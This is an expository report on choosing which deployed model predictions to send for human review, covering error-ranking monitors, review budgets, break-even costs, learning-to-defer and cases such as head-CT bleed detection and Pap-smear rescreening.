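# Auditing individual model predictions after deployment: which cases to send for human review, and how a second model can help choose them

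## What does it mean to audit a single prediction?

In this report, auditing a prediction means having a human expert check it, either before or after someone acts on it. This is narrower than auditing a whole system or company, which is what the word often means. Auditing individual predictions is a way to supervise a machine learning model that is already in use, such as one that reads scans or scores card payments. Some of the model's predictions are wrong, but it makes far more of them than experts have time to check. Much of the research is therefore about building a score that ranks predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, which helps choose the few that experts review.

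### One head scan

A patient has a CT scan of the head, and a commercial program searches the images for intracranial hemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). The program returns "negative", meaning it found no bleeding. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Stanford's radiology department, tests a way to decide how much to trust a result like this one.

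The program that reads the scan is the *primary model*, a term that fits any deployed model whose predictions are under audit. A hospital cannot look inside a commercial product, so the researchers trained five other networks on the same task and ran each scan through all five. Together, the five networks form the *monitor*, a second system that estimates how likely the primary model is to be wrong on a given scan. Its score is the share of the five networks that agree with the primary model, and a lower score suggests that an error is more likely. If the primary model returns "negative" and all five networks agree, the radiologist can rely on the reading more than usual. If only some agree, the radiologist gives it the usual weight. If none agree, the system raises a *flag*, and a radiologist, the *reviewer*, reads the scan as they would without any AI. The reviewer either confirms that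 there is no bleed and the reading goes out unchanged, or finds a bleed and corrects the reading.

This was a retrospective test on 2,919 stored scans, so no patient's care depended on it. Under this design, a radiologist still reads every scan, and the flag only changes how much weight the AI's reading deserves. The reported counts add up to 2,076 scans that the primary model called negative, of which 532 contained a bleed. Bleeds were present in 45% of the test scans, against about 17% of the hospital's own recent caseload, so a negative reading was wrong more often than it would be in daily work. In 117 of the 532, all five networks agreed with the wrong reading. No threshold on agreement could have flagged those scans without flagging every negative reading. Most errors that the monitor and the primary model shared involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely mimic one.

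*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) describes the same sequence for language models that answer mathematics problems: solve, score, select, intervene, release. The select step is limited by the *review budget*, the share of predictions that reviewers have time to check. A budget of 5% means that a person checks one answer in twenty. With a fixed budget, only the order of the scores matters, because the reviewer takes the worst-scoring 5% whether or not the scores are accurate as probabilities. Fang and colleagues instead set a threshold, which is simpler to explain to a radiologist but lets the number of flags vary with the day's cases.

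Choosing the worst-scoring cases is called *targeted review*. An alternative is *fixed-share review*, in which the reviewer checks a set percentage of cases, drawn at random.

### Right or wrong, flagged or not

A prediction is right or wrong, and the auditing system either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) name the two that count as failures of the auditing system. A flag on a correct prediction is an "audit cost", because it makes work for a reviewer and changes nothing. An unflagged wrong prediction is an "audit risk". The table gives invented numbers for all four outcomes, for a model that makes 1,000 predictions, gets 100 of them wrong and has a review budget of 5%.

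| | Flagged (50) | Not flagged (950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong (100)** | Error caught: 30 | Missed error, "audit risk": 70 |
| **Right (900)** | Needless review, "audit cost": 20 | Correct and left alone: 880 |

The 20 needless reviews are *false alarms*. *Error recall* is the share of all wrong predictions that reach a reviewer, here 30%. *Residual risk* is the error rate among the predictions that nobody reviewed, here 70 out of 950, or 7.4%. Gulati and Wunder prove that these last two quantities carry the same information once the budget and the overall error rate are fixed:

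residual risk = error rate × (1 − error recall) ÷ (1 − review budget)

With the numbers above, that is 0.10 × 0.70 ÷ 0.95. If the fixed share is instead chosen at random, the reviewer still corrects some mistakes, but the unreviewed predictions remain as unreliable as before. Fifty predictions drawn at random will contain about five errors, so recall is 5%, the two brackets in the formula cancel, and residual risk stays at 10%.

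A better score can reduce both missed errors and needless reviews by replacing false alarms in the queue with real errors. Increasing the review budget catches more errors but normally adds needless reviews too, and the trade-off depends heavily on how common errors are. For negative readings, Fang and colleagues estimated a false-alarm rate of 1.1% and a relative gain in accuracy of 3.4% when 30% of patients had a bleed. When 5% had one, the false-alarm rate was 1.4% and the gain only 0.41%, because the primary model's negative readings were already nearly always right. How many needless reviews to accept to avoid one missed bleed depends on the harm of a missed bleed and the burden of a review. If someone can put figures on both, Chow's rejection rule, from early work on pattern recognition, can be used to set the trade-off.

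Fang and colleagues assume that the reviewer always gets the right answer, as do Banerjee and colleagues. Counting all 30 flagged errors in the table as caught relies on the same assumption. But a tired radiologist may approve a wrong reading, in which case the review has taken time without stopping the error.

### Why the choice rests on a proxy

Nobody can fill in that table on the day of the scan, because the hospital doesn't yet know which readings are wrong. If it did, it would correct them and wouldn't need a monitor.

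Sometimes the true answer is available but takes an expert's time to get, as with the head scan. Often it does not exist yet. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 18 breast cancers diagnosed after a negative screening mammogram. The median gap between the mammogram and the diagnosis was 239 days, and the shortest was 98. The AI tool had given 8 of the 18 mammograms a low risk score, and for months no outcome could distinguish those 8 from the thousands of correct low scores.

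*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this interval the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers notice charges they did not make. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) describes a worse version in lending and medical screening, where the answer arrives only for the people the model let through. A lender that turns an applicant down never learns whether that person would have repaid. An error rate calculated only from the known outcomes can therefore be misleading.

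The choice of cases therefore has to depend on a proxy, something measurable at the time of prediction that tends to differ between right and wrong outputs. The most familiar is the *confidence score*, a number the primary model produces to indicate how likely its output is to be correct. Another is agreement among other models, as in the head-scan example.

There are decent reasons to expect that useful proxies exist. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, separates two conditions under which a prediction is at risk. The first is ambiguity, where similar inputs have had different true answers or the model is of a kind that cannot capture the pattern. More data may not help in either situation. The second is novelty, where the case is too unlike anything in the training data. *Can You Trust This Prediction?*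 (Schulam and Saria, 2019), an early statement of the idea of auditing single predictions from a finished model, uses closely related criteria. It treats a prediction as trustworthy if the training data contained similar cases and the model did well on them.

A proxy is still not a test of correctness. Banerjee and colleagues point out that several models can agree and all be wrong, as happened with the 117 scans.

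### Before release or after it

*Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (Lundström and Lindvall, 2022) separates checks that a diagnostician makes while working on a patient from checks on finished cases, often in large batches. Reviewing a prediction before the result is released can still protect the patient, but it requires a reviewer to be free at that moment and delays the result. A later review can happen whenever there is time, but someone may already have acted on the error. The hospital can sometimes call the patient back.

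Britain's health service has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). One proposed remedy is to let AI report normal chest X-rays without a human. British law does not currently allow this, because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report.

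If the law changed and a radiologist's signature were no longer required, hospitals would lose the most convenient form of later review, which is to compare the AI's output with the radiologist's own report and look into discrepancies. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found this approach fairly common among people who had evaluated such tools, although ten participants were not monitoring their AI at all, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. With autonomous reporting, there is no radiologist's report to compare against. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could instead read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI had called normal, which is fixed-share review after release. Lundström and Lindvall mention spot checks weighted towards the types of case where errors are more likely, which can also be done after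 release.

### One prediction or the whole model

Testing a model is different from auditing its predictions, even when the same radiologist does both. To test a model, a hospital collects a representative set of its own cases, establishes the true answers and measures how often the model is right. The result is an average, so knowing that a model is right 95% of the time doesn't help the hospital find the 5% of predictions that are wrong. Schulam and Saria argue that a model with a low average error can still make large errors on particular types of input.

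A test result also doesn't stay valid forever. *Distribution shift* is a change between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use, and Solozobov divides it into three kinds. The inputs may change, for example when new software on a CT scanner alters how the images look. The mix of answers may change, as when a hospital starts taking more patients with serious injuries and bleeds become more frequent. Or the link between input and answer may change. If fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, a kind of payment that used to be safe no longer is.

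Many organisations watch for shift by tracking averages over time, but averages can move for reasons unrelated to the model. In figures from Fang and colleagues, the same model's negative readings were right 93% of the time when 15% of patients had a bleed and 98% of the time when 5% did. An alarm tied to accuracy could therefore go off when patients from one ward replace patients from another, and Prati and de Faria warn about this kind of false alarm. Monitoring can also miss a real change, which is worse. Solozobov added artificial shifts to a set of about 590,000 card transactions and tried to detect them without using the true answers. The method caught every change in the inputs but missed the shifts that altered only the link between input and answer, which no method that looks at inputs alone could detect.

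A product from the Berlin company Vara illustrates the two kinds of oversight. In September 2026 the company announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. All other exams still go to at least one radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The software sorts individual exams, but its safety system monitors whole screening sites, tracking each site's equipment, daily performance signals and cancer detection rate. When a signal leaves its set limits, the system sends all of that site's exams back to radiologists. This should catch a general problem at a site, but a single missed cancer would not trigger it if the site's signals stayed within their limits.

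Audits of single predictions can help assess the model as a whole, and Lundström and Lindvall recommend logging each time an expert overrules the AI. Such logs need careful reading because the flagged cases were chosen for looking suspicious. In the invented example above, 30 of the 50 flagged predictions were wrong, but that 60% is six times the model's overall error rate.

### Where the idea comes from

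The practice draws on computer science, quality control and medicine. Classifiers that may abstain come from computer science. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces them to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow, while Hendrickx and colleagues start from work by Chow and by Martin Hellman in 1970. Inspecting a share of finished work comes from industrial and laboratory quality control, which includes rescreening laboratory slides. The second reading comes from medicine. In the breast screening programme behind *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Double reading still misses some cancers. In the UK's programme, which also uses it, about 20% of the cancers found between screening rounds turn out in retrospect to have been missed, according to *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval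 cancers*.

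## When is a prediction worth a reviewer's time?

In double reading, a second reader examines every mammogram, regardless of what the first reader concluded. Few organisations could afford to review every prediction a model makes, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to check. The simplest rule compares the cost of a review with the loss it is expected to prevent.

### The break-even probability

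Suppose a prediction has a probability p of being wrong, and an error that nobody catches costs C. If nobody reviews the prediction, the expected loss is p × C. A review costs c, and a reviewer who sees a wrong prediction corrects it with probability s. After a review, the expected loss is the fee c plus p × (1 − s) × C, which covers the errors the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper option when

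p × s × C > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (s × C)

If a review costs $5, an uncaught error costs $200 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the break-even probability of error is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or about 3.1%. Reviewing a prediction with a 10% chance of being wrong costs $5 and saves $16 on average. With a 1% chance, the review saves only $1.60 on average, which is less than it costs. If the model's overall error rate is above the break-even probability, even reviewing randomly chosen predictions saves more than it costs on average, though well-targeted reviews save more.

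| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None (c = $5, C = $200, s = 0.8) | 3.1% |
| Review costs $10 | 6.3% |
| Uncaught error costs $1,000 | 0.6% |
| Uncaught error costs $50 | 12.5% |
| Reviewer catches every error | 2.5% |
| Reviewer catches half of errors | 5.0% |
| Reviewer catches 80% but also spoils 2% of correct predictions | 5.5% |

Doubling the review cost doubles the break-even, and doubling the cost of an error halves it. The cost of an error is often the hardest figure to estimate, and an estimate ten times too high makes the break-even ten times too low.

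The last row needs an extra term. Reviewers sometimes change a correct prediction to a wrong one. If this happens with probability f, and the new error also costs C, a review adds an expected loss of (1 − p) × f × C. The break-even becomes

p > (c + f × C) ÷ ((s + f) × C)

Even a small f matters because most predictions near the threshold are right. At an error probability of 3.1%, a reviewer sees about 31 correct predictions for every wrong one, so they have many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. If f is 2%, even a free review does more harm than good when the error probability is below 2.4%.

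Errors also differ in severity. The hospital knows what the model predicted, so it knows which kind of mistake is possible. If a missed bleed costs $2,000 and a needless alarm costs $50, review breaks even at an error probability of 0.3% for negative readings and 12.5% for positive ones. Ranking cases by error probability alone would put them in the wrong order. Reviewing a reading with a 1% chance of a $2,000 error saves $16 on average, while reviewing one with a 10% chance of a $50 error saves $4.

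*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compares an AI system with an emergency physician on chest X-rays. Treating an X-ray as abnormal when either one flagged it raised sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities found) to 90.0%, but specificity (the share of normal X-rays correctly cleared) fell from 97.0% for the AI alone to 90.0%. The study argues against judging this trade-off by a single accuracy figure, since a missed collapsed lung is much riskier than an unnecessary confirmatory check.

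### Chow's rule and its descendants

C.-K. Chow worked out the original rule in 1957 for machines that read characters, and developed it further in 1970. The machine gives its most probable answer unless the chance of that answer being wrong exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it rejects the input and leaves it to someone else. The threshold is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. This is the break-even formula with a perfect reviewer, and in the example it gives 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%. When there are two possible answers, the more probable one is wrong at most half the time, so the machine never rejects anything if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error.

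Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, not just scores that rank cases correctly. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. On medical exam questions where all 20 answers matched, the larger of their two main models was right only 79% of the time. A system that treated full agreement as certainty would have sent none of those answers for review.

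Conformal prediction does not assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. It uses past cases with known answers to choose a cut-off, then returns the set of labels that pass it. It chooses the cut-off so that this set contains the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the set can hold one label, both or neither. A natural rule is to act on the label when the set holds only one, and send all other cases to a reviewer.

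*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested this on 15 datasets in which the more serious outcome is rare. A single cut-off for all cases could meet the 90% target overall while almost always leaving out the rare label. In data on truck component failures, the prediction sets included the label "failure" for fewer than 1% of the real failures. Setting a separate cut-off for each label raised the average share of rare cases covered from 30.5% to 92.2%.

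They then calculated the highest review fee at which referral still pays:

break-even fee = (error cost without review − remaining error cost with review) ÷ share of cases referred

With the cost of a false positive set at 1, raising the cost of a missed positive from 5 to 50 raised the break-even fee from 0.82 to 4.35. This fee is an average over all the referred cases, so a fee just below it makes referring the whole group worthwhile, even though some cases would not be worth reviewing on their own. Referral still produced savings as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

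The size of the savings is less clear. At a fee of 0.5, Singh and colleagues report an average cost of 0.313 per case, 38.6% below the 0.510 they report for a cost-tuned classifier without review. But their summary table lists that classifier's cost as 0.340, which would reduce the saving to about 8%. In the same table, the cost-controlled method refers 71.9% of cases on average, far more than most review teams could handle.

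### When the human is no better

A case that is difficult for the model may be just as difficult for the expert. Chow's rule cannot account for this because it assigns every rejection the same penalty. *Learning to defer* uses training data that include human decisions as well as true answers, so the system can learn which cases the human handles better than the model. David Madras and colleagues described it in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published what became a standard training method in 2020.

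*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to choose whoever has the lowest expected loss after adding the fee for consulting them. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $200, the human's chance of error must be more than 2.5 percentage points below the model's for the review to be worthwhile. If the model has a 30% chance of misreading a blurred scan and the radiologist has a 29% chance, the scan stays with the model. A clearer scan, on which the model has an 8% chance of error and the radiologist 2%, goes to the radiologist. Ranking the scans by the model's chance of error would have put the blurred one first.

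This is the break-even rule with the reviewer's s and f estimated for each case instead of fixed across cases. The human in learning to defer usually makes a fresh decision, while a reviewer in an audit starts from the model's answer.

Mozannar and Sontag train such a system by adding "defer" to the labels it can output. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, used this approach and added the disagreement among 50 networks as an input. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, their version deferred 36% of patients, against 69% for the version without that input, and both reached the same score on the patients they did not defer. However, their training formula has no term for how accurate the doctors are, so the system learned where the networks were unsure but not where doctors were better.

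Human decisions on training cases are expensive to collect. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the usual expert queries. Their budget covers training only and does not limit how many cases go to experts once the system is in use.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents a clinical example, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). CoDoC is designed for hospitals that cannot modify the AI they buy, so it needs only a confidence score from the AI. The researchers collected past cases with that score, the clinicians' decision and the true answer from a biopsy or laboratory test. From these they estimated how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each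 level of the score, smoothing the estimates because there were few confirmed cancers. CoDoC defers to clinicians when the score falls in a range where, by these estimates, they do better than the AI.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Compared with double reading of every case, CoDoC found as many cancers and reduced recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000. Human reads fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The abstract reports a 25% cut in false positives, but the specificities (96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC) imply about 20%.

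In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three commercial AI systems but brought no gain for the two strongest. To test whether a better deferral rule would have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC train on the test answers and choose up to ten separate score ranges, but there was still almost nothing to gain. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for reviews.

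All of these results come from simulated workflows on past data, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical" in its announcement. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in July 2023. The researchers released their code and called for prospective studies. Their training objective balances sensitivity against specificity but does not account for the clinician's time. Researchers have tried to include that time in much of the later work on deferral.

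### A price per review or a limit on hours

If an organisation pays for each review and can buy as many as it wants, it can decide separately whether each prediction is worth reviewing. The number of reviews then rises and falls with the number of doubtful cases. If reviewers have a fixed number of hours, checking one prediction means leaving another unchecked.

Suppose 12% of predictions exceed the 3.1% break-even but reviewers have time for only 5%. They should take the cases where a review saves most, which raises the effective threshold to, say, 9%. The last review that fits saves 0.09 × 0.8 × $200, or $14.40, and one more would save nearly as much. This value is the *shadow price* of reviewer time. Since it is well above the $5 a review costs, the organisation should hire more reviewers. If salaried reviewers are idle, an extra check costs almost nothing, and the main reason not to add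 one is the risk that the reviewer will change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove that the best rule subtracts a shadow price from the expected accuracy of each person or model, then gives the case to whichever has the highest result. A human who is to handle 10% of cases should get the 10% where their advantage over the model is greatest. If the limit were instead a cap on total spending, a cheap and accurate model could take every case.

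In practice, cases arrive one by one, so whoever selects them for review can't know how doubtful later cases will be. One solution is to collect cases into batches and choose which to review within each batch. In a test on bank marketing records, with two models standing in for the human and the AI, Wu and colleagues found that batches of 100 reduced errors modestly, but each case waited longer for its answer. Very large batches did worse because the system was slower to learn which model suited which cases.

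The decision to send a case for review can also account for delay. In the system Saketos and colleagues designed, a language model's answer goes to an expert only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the review fee plus a penalty for the delay that the case adds to the queue. They set the fee at a quarter of the cost of an error, so if experts answered at once, review would be worthwhile above an error probability of 25%. With slow experts and a small delay penalty, the threshold under their formula is 31% or more, and it rises as the queue grows. The calculation assumes that experts are always right.

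Their system also has to learn how reliable the model is, and only reviewed answers provide evidence. If it relied on early averages, a lucky run of correct answers could lead it to stop reviewing a whole group, and it would never get the evidence to correct the mistake. It therefore starts with pessimistic estimates of the model's reliability and sends more cases to experts at first.

Reviewers can also become less accurate as they tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. They trained a deferral system that counts how many cases the human has already handled and keeps the total between a lower and an upper limit. One of their simulated experts starts at 90% accuracy, improves to 100% after a short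 warm-up and then declines towards 70%. The system was more accurate than earlier methods at the same human workload, but the fatigue was simulated in every experiment. In the $5 example, a fall in the reviewer's detection rate from 80% to 50% raises the break-even from 3.1% to 5.0%, so a prediction worth checking in the morning may not be worth checking late in the day.

### How much of a case to check

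So far we have assumed that every review takes the same amount of time, but a reviewer can spend two minutes on a case or twenty. The reasoning for choosing which cases to review also applies to how long to spend on each one. Montreuil and colleagues show that an extra source of information is worth buying only if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee, and that its value depends on who will use it.

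Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this choice for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. The study covers audits of human officials' casework, not of a model's predictions. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the benefit costs, so many want to check decisions before paying benefits.

The simulation compares two kinds of check. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search chosen categories of each case, such as earned income or housing costs. Searching a category takes 10 minutes, costs the state $5 in labour, and succeeds half the time when there is an error. In the second, an AI system flags a specific discrepancy. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, 80% of flags are real errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those.

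Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, risk-based review brought 25 below it and AI flags alone brought 19. The flags did worse because they cannot reveal income that an applicant never reported. Checking flagged cases first and then searching the unflagged ones brought 26 below the threshold. Where both this combination and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review cost a median of about seven times as much.

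Much of that gap follows from the assumptions. A flag check takes about 8 minutes per corrected error, while a category search takes at least 20 minutes per success, even if every category searched contains an error. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of category searches to 80%, the ratio fell from seven to 2.8. The accuracy of the AI flags is also assumed rather than measured. But even when the risk ranking identified exactly which cases contained errors, risk-based review took three times as much reviewer time as the combination, because reviewers still had to find the error within each case.

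When reviewers check a flag in the combined approach, they save effort by not searching the rest of the case, but they miss any other errors in it. This is partly why the District of Columbia stayed above the threshold. When reviewers also searched the unflagged categories of those cases, all 27 jurisdictions fell below it, but this usually took more effort.

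## How much better is targeted review than checking a fixed share?

A risk ranking saves reviewers' time only if it puts the errors near the top. The natural benchmark is a random sample of the same size, which takes as long to review and needs no ranking.

### Counting the errors that get through

With b for the review budget, π for the overall error rate and R for error recall, the formula that Gulati and Wunder prove for residual risk becomes:

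residual risk = π × (1 − R) ÷ (1 − b)

This follows from counting errors. Out of N predictions, π × N are wrong. Reviewers see a share R of those errors, so (1 − R) × π × N errors remain among the (1 − b) × N unreviewed predictions. The error rate among unreviewed predictions is therefore (1 − R) × π / (1 − b).

A random draw has R equal to b on average, so it leaves residual risk at π whatever the budget. A ranking helps when R is larger than b. The ratio R ÷ b, called *enrichment*, is how many times as many errors the ranking finds as a random draw of the same size would find on average. A ranking that finds 35% of errors in 10% of the predictions has an enrichment of 3.5. Because recall cannot exceed 100%, enrichment cannot exceed 1 ÷ b, so it can be at most 2 when half of all predictions are reviewed.

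By the same formula, switching to a better ranking at the same budget lowers residual risk by the gain in recall multiplied by π ÷ (1 − b). At a 5% budget, ten extra points of recall lower residual risk by about 2.1 percentage points if 20% of predictions are wrong, but by only 0.2 points if 2% are. Gulati and Wunder therefore advise comparing reductions in residual risk only between scores tested on the same population.

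### Ten thousand predictions

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, 400 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 1,000. As in the break-even example, a review costs $5, an uncaught error costs $200, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. Reviewing a wrong prediction therefore avoids $160 in error costs on average.

| | Errors reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors that get through | Residual risk | Net saving |
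|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 40 | 32 | 368 | 4.0% | $1,400 |
| Targeted tenth, 35% recall | 140 | 112 | 288 | 2.9% | $17,400 |
| Everything | 400 | 320 | 80 | (nothing unreviewed) | $14,000 |

Reviewing a random tenth of the predictions saves 40 × $160, or $6,400, and costs $5,000. Reviewing the targeted tenth costs the same and saves $22,400. The difference is $16,000, so the organisation should pay at most that much for the ranking, or $1.60 per prediction.

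The figure for the random tenth is an average over possible samples. About 19 in 20 of those samples would contain between 28 and 52 errors, so the result would range from a loss of about $500 to a gain of about $3,300.

Reviewing every prediction lets through 80 errors, compared with 288 when only the targeted tenth is reviewed, but it saves less money. The 9,000 predictions outside the targeted tenth contain 260 errors, a rate of 2.9%, which is slightly below the break-even probability of 3.1% for these costs. If an error cost more than about $216 instead of $200, reviewing everything would save more than reviewing only the targeted tenth. An organisation that knows its error costs only to within 10% therefore could not tell which option is cheaper.

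### Where targeting stops paying

Stopping after one tenth is also arbitrary. At these prices, a batch of 1,000 reviews pays for itself if it contains at least 32 errors. The table extends the example to the later tenths of the list, using invented but plausible numbers for them.

| Part of the ranked list | Errors in it | Net saving from reviewing it | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 140 | $17,400 | $17,400 |
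| Second | 60 | $4,600 | $22,000 |
| Third | 40 | $1,400 | $23,400 |
| Fourth | 32 | $120 | $23,520 |
| Fifth | 28 | −$520 | $23,000 |
| Sixth to tenth | 100 | −$9,000 | $14,000 |

The best place to stop reviewing is after the fourth tenth of cases, although the first two tenths produce nearly all the financial gain. The third tenth contains no more errors than a random sample of the same size would, but reviewing it is still profitable because this model's overall error rate, 4%, is above the break-even rate.

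When errors are rarer, the first tenth may be the only part worth reviewing. Reviewing it pays if the overall error rate multiplied by the enrichment exceeds the break-even probability. With an error rate of 1%, a random tenth loses $3,400, while a targeted tenth with 35% recall gains $600. Below an error rate of about 0.9%, the targeted tenth loses money too. A smaller queue might still pay if the ranking concentrates enough errors in its top 1% or 2%.

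### Why AUROC can mislead

Researchers often summarise a ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that does not depend on the review budget. It is the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen wrong prediction as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The name refers to a curve that plots the share of wrong predictions flagged against the share of right predictions flagged as the threshold for flagging loosens, and the area under that curve equals this probability.

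Gulati and Wunder's second identity ties this number to error recall:

average error recall over all budgets = π ÷ 2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

A reviewer working down the list reaches a given wrong prediction at some budget, and it counts as found at that budget and every larger one. The share of budgets at which it counts as found is therefore the share of predictions ranked below it. On average, a wrong prediction ranks above a share of the right predictions equal to the AUROC, and above half of the other wrong ones, because exactly one error in any pair ranks above the other. Right predictions make up 1 − π of the list and wrong ones π, so the two terms are (1 − π) × AUROC and π/2.

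So AUROC gives a review budget of 80% as much weight as a budget of 5%, though few organisations will ever review 80% of their predictions. Two scores with similar AUROCs can therefore perform very differently at a given budget. In an invented example, two scores each rank the same 10,000 predictions, 400 of them wrong, from most to least suspect. Score A puts 240 of the errors at the top and scatters the other 160 at random through the rest of the list. Score B spreads all 400 evenly through the top 42%. Both have an AUROC of about 0.8. With a 5% budget, the reviewed cases include 61% of the errors under score A and 12% under score B. With a 42% budget, they include 76% under A and all of them under B.

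Real scores differ less dramatically, but two with similar AUROCs can still catch different shares of the errors when the review budget is small. On school mathematics problems answered by the language model Qwen2.5 7B, Gulati and Wunder compared the model's own judgement of its answers with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The AUROCs were 0.873 for the judgement and 0.858 for the probe, a difference that could be due to chance. But when 5% of answers were reviewed, choosing them with the probe caught 40% of the errors, while choosing them with the judgement caught 31%. At a 20% budget, the difference was no longer clear. A small review team should therefore compare scores by their recall at its actual budget.

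### A real comparison: rescreening Pap smears

The closest real test of targeted against random review comes from cervical screening in the 1990s, though it audited human readings rather than model predictions. Cytotechnologists, laboratory workers trained to examine cells, read Pap smears and called most of them negative. A machine then helped choose which negative slides a second person should read.

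Under a US federal regulation (42 CFR 493.1274), a laboratory must review a fixed share of the gynecologic cases that its cytotechnologists read as negative. The share must be at least 10%, and the laboratory must finish the review before it reports those results. It must choose some of the cases at random from its whole caseload and others from patients whose records suggest an above-average risk of cervical cancer.

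In September 1995 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, approved the AutoPap 300 QC, a machine made by NeoPath. It scanned slides and scored how likely each one was to be abnormal. Since a person had already called every slide in the pool negative, a high score also meant that the person might have made a mistake.

Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested the machine at six centres. Each day a centre took a block of up to 150 consecutive negative slides. The machine scored every slide and cytotechnologists rescreened them all, so the researchers could compare the slides the machine scored highest with a random selection from the same set. Among 14,914 cases, false negatives (abnormal slides that the first reader had called negative) were three to five times as common in the top-scoring tenth as in a random selection. That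 tenth contained 35% of all the false negatives and 52% of those that showed at least a low-grade lesion, a mild but definite abnormality.

Reviewing 10% of the slides and catching 35% of the errors lowers the error rate among the unreviewed slides by 28%, according to the residual-risk formula, whatever the initial rate. The rate of more serious misses falls by 47%. Reviewing a random 10% would leave both rates unchanged.

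Patten worked at NeoPath, so the manufacturer took part in this study. The 35% is a share of the errors that a second reading found, and second readers miss errors too. Rescreening also can't find abnormal cells that never reached the slide. In January 1999 the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, a US government body, estimated that this kind of sampling error accounts for about two thirds of all false negatives. If so, finding 35% of the reading errors means finding roughly 12% of all false negatives.

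The agency was more optimistic about the machine than the trial supports. It expected 70–80% of the slides missed by manual screening to turn up among the 10–15% that AutoPap selected. A possible reason is that results looked much better on slides already known to be abnormal. In a companion study, Patten and colleagues ran archived positive slides through the machine and counted how many scored in the top tenth:

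| Abnormality in the archived slides | Share in the top-scoring tenth |
|---|---|
| Atypical glandular cells of uncertain significance | 34% |
| Low-grade lesion | 57% |
| High-grade lesion | 82% |
| Carcinoma | 78% |

Human readers had found these abnormalities, though, and the ones they miss may well be harder for a machine to see.

### When the review volumes differ

A change in workload can easily be mistaken for better targeting, as a before-and-after study from one laboratory shows. *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears* (Marshall, 1999) covers March to August 1997, when the laboratory used AutoPap scores and patients' risk status to select slides for rescreening. The year before, it had used a random 10% together with risk status. With AutoPap, the rate at which rescreening found missed abnormalities rose 2.3-fold for atypical cells, 2.8-fold for low-grade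 lesions and 5.6-fold for high-grade lesions.

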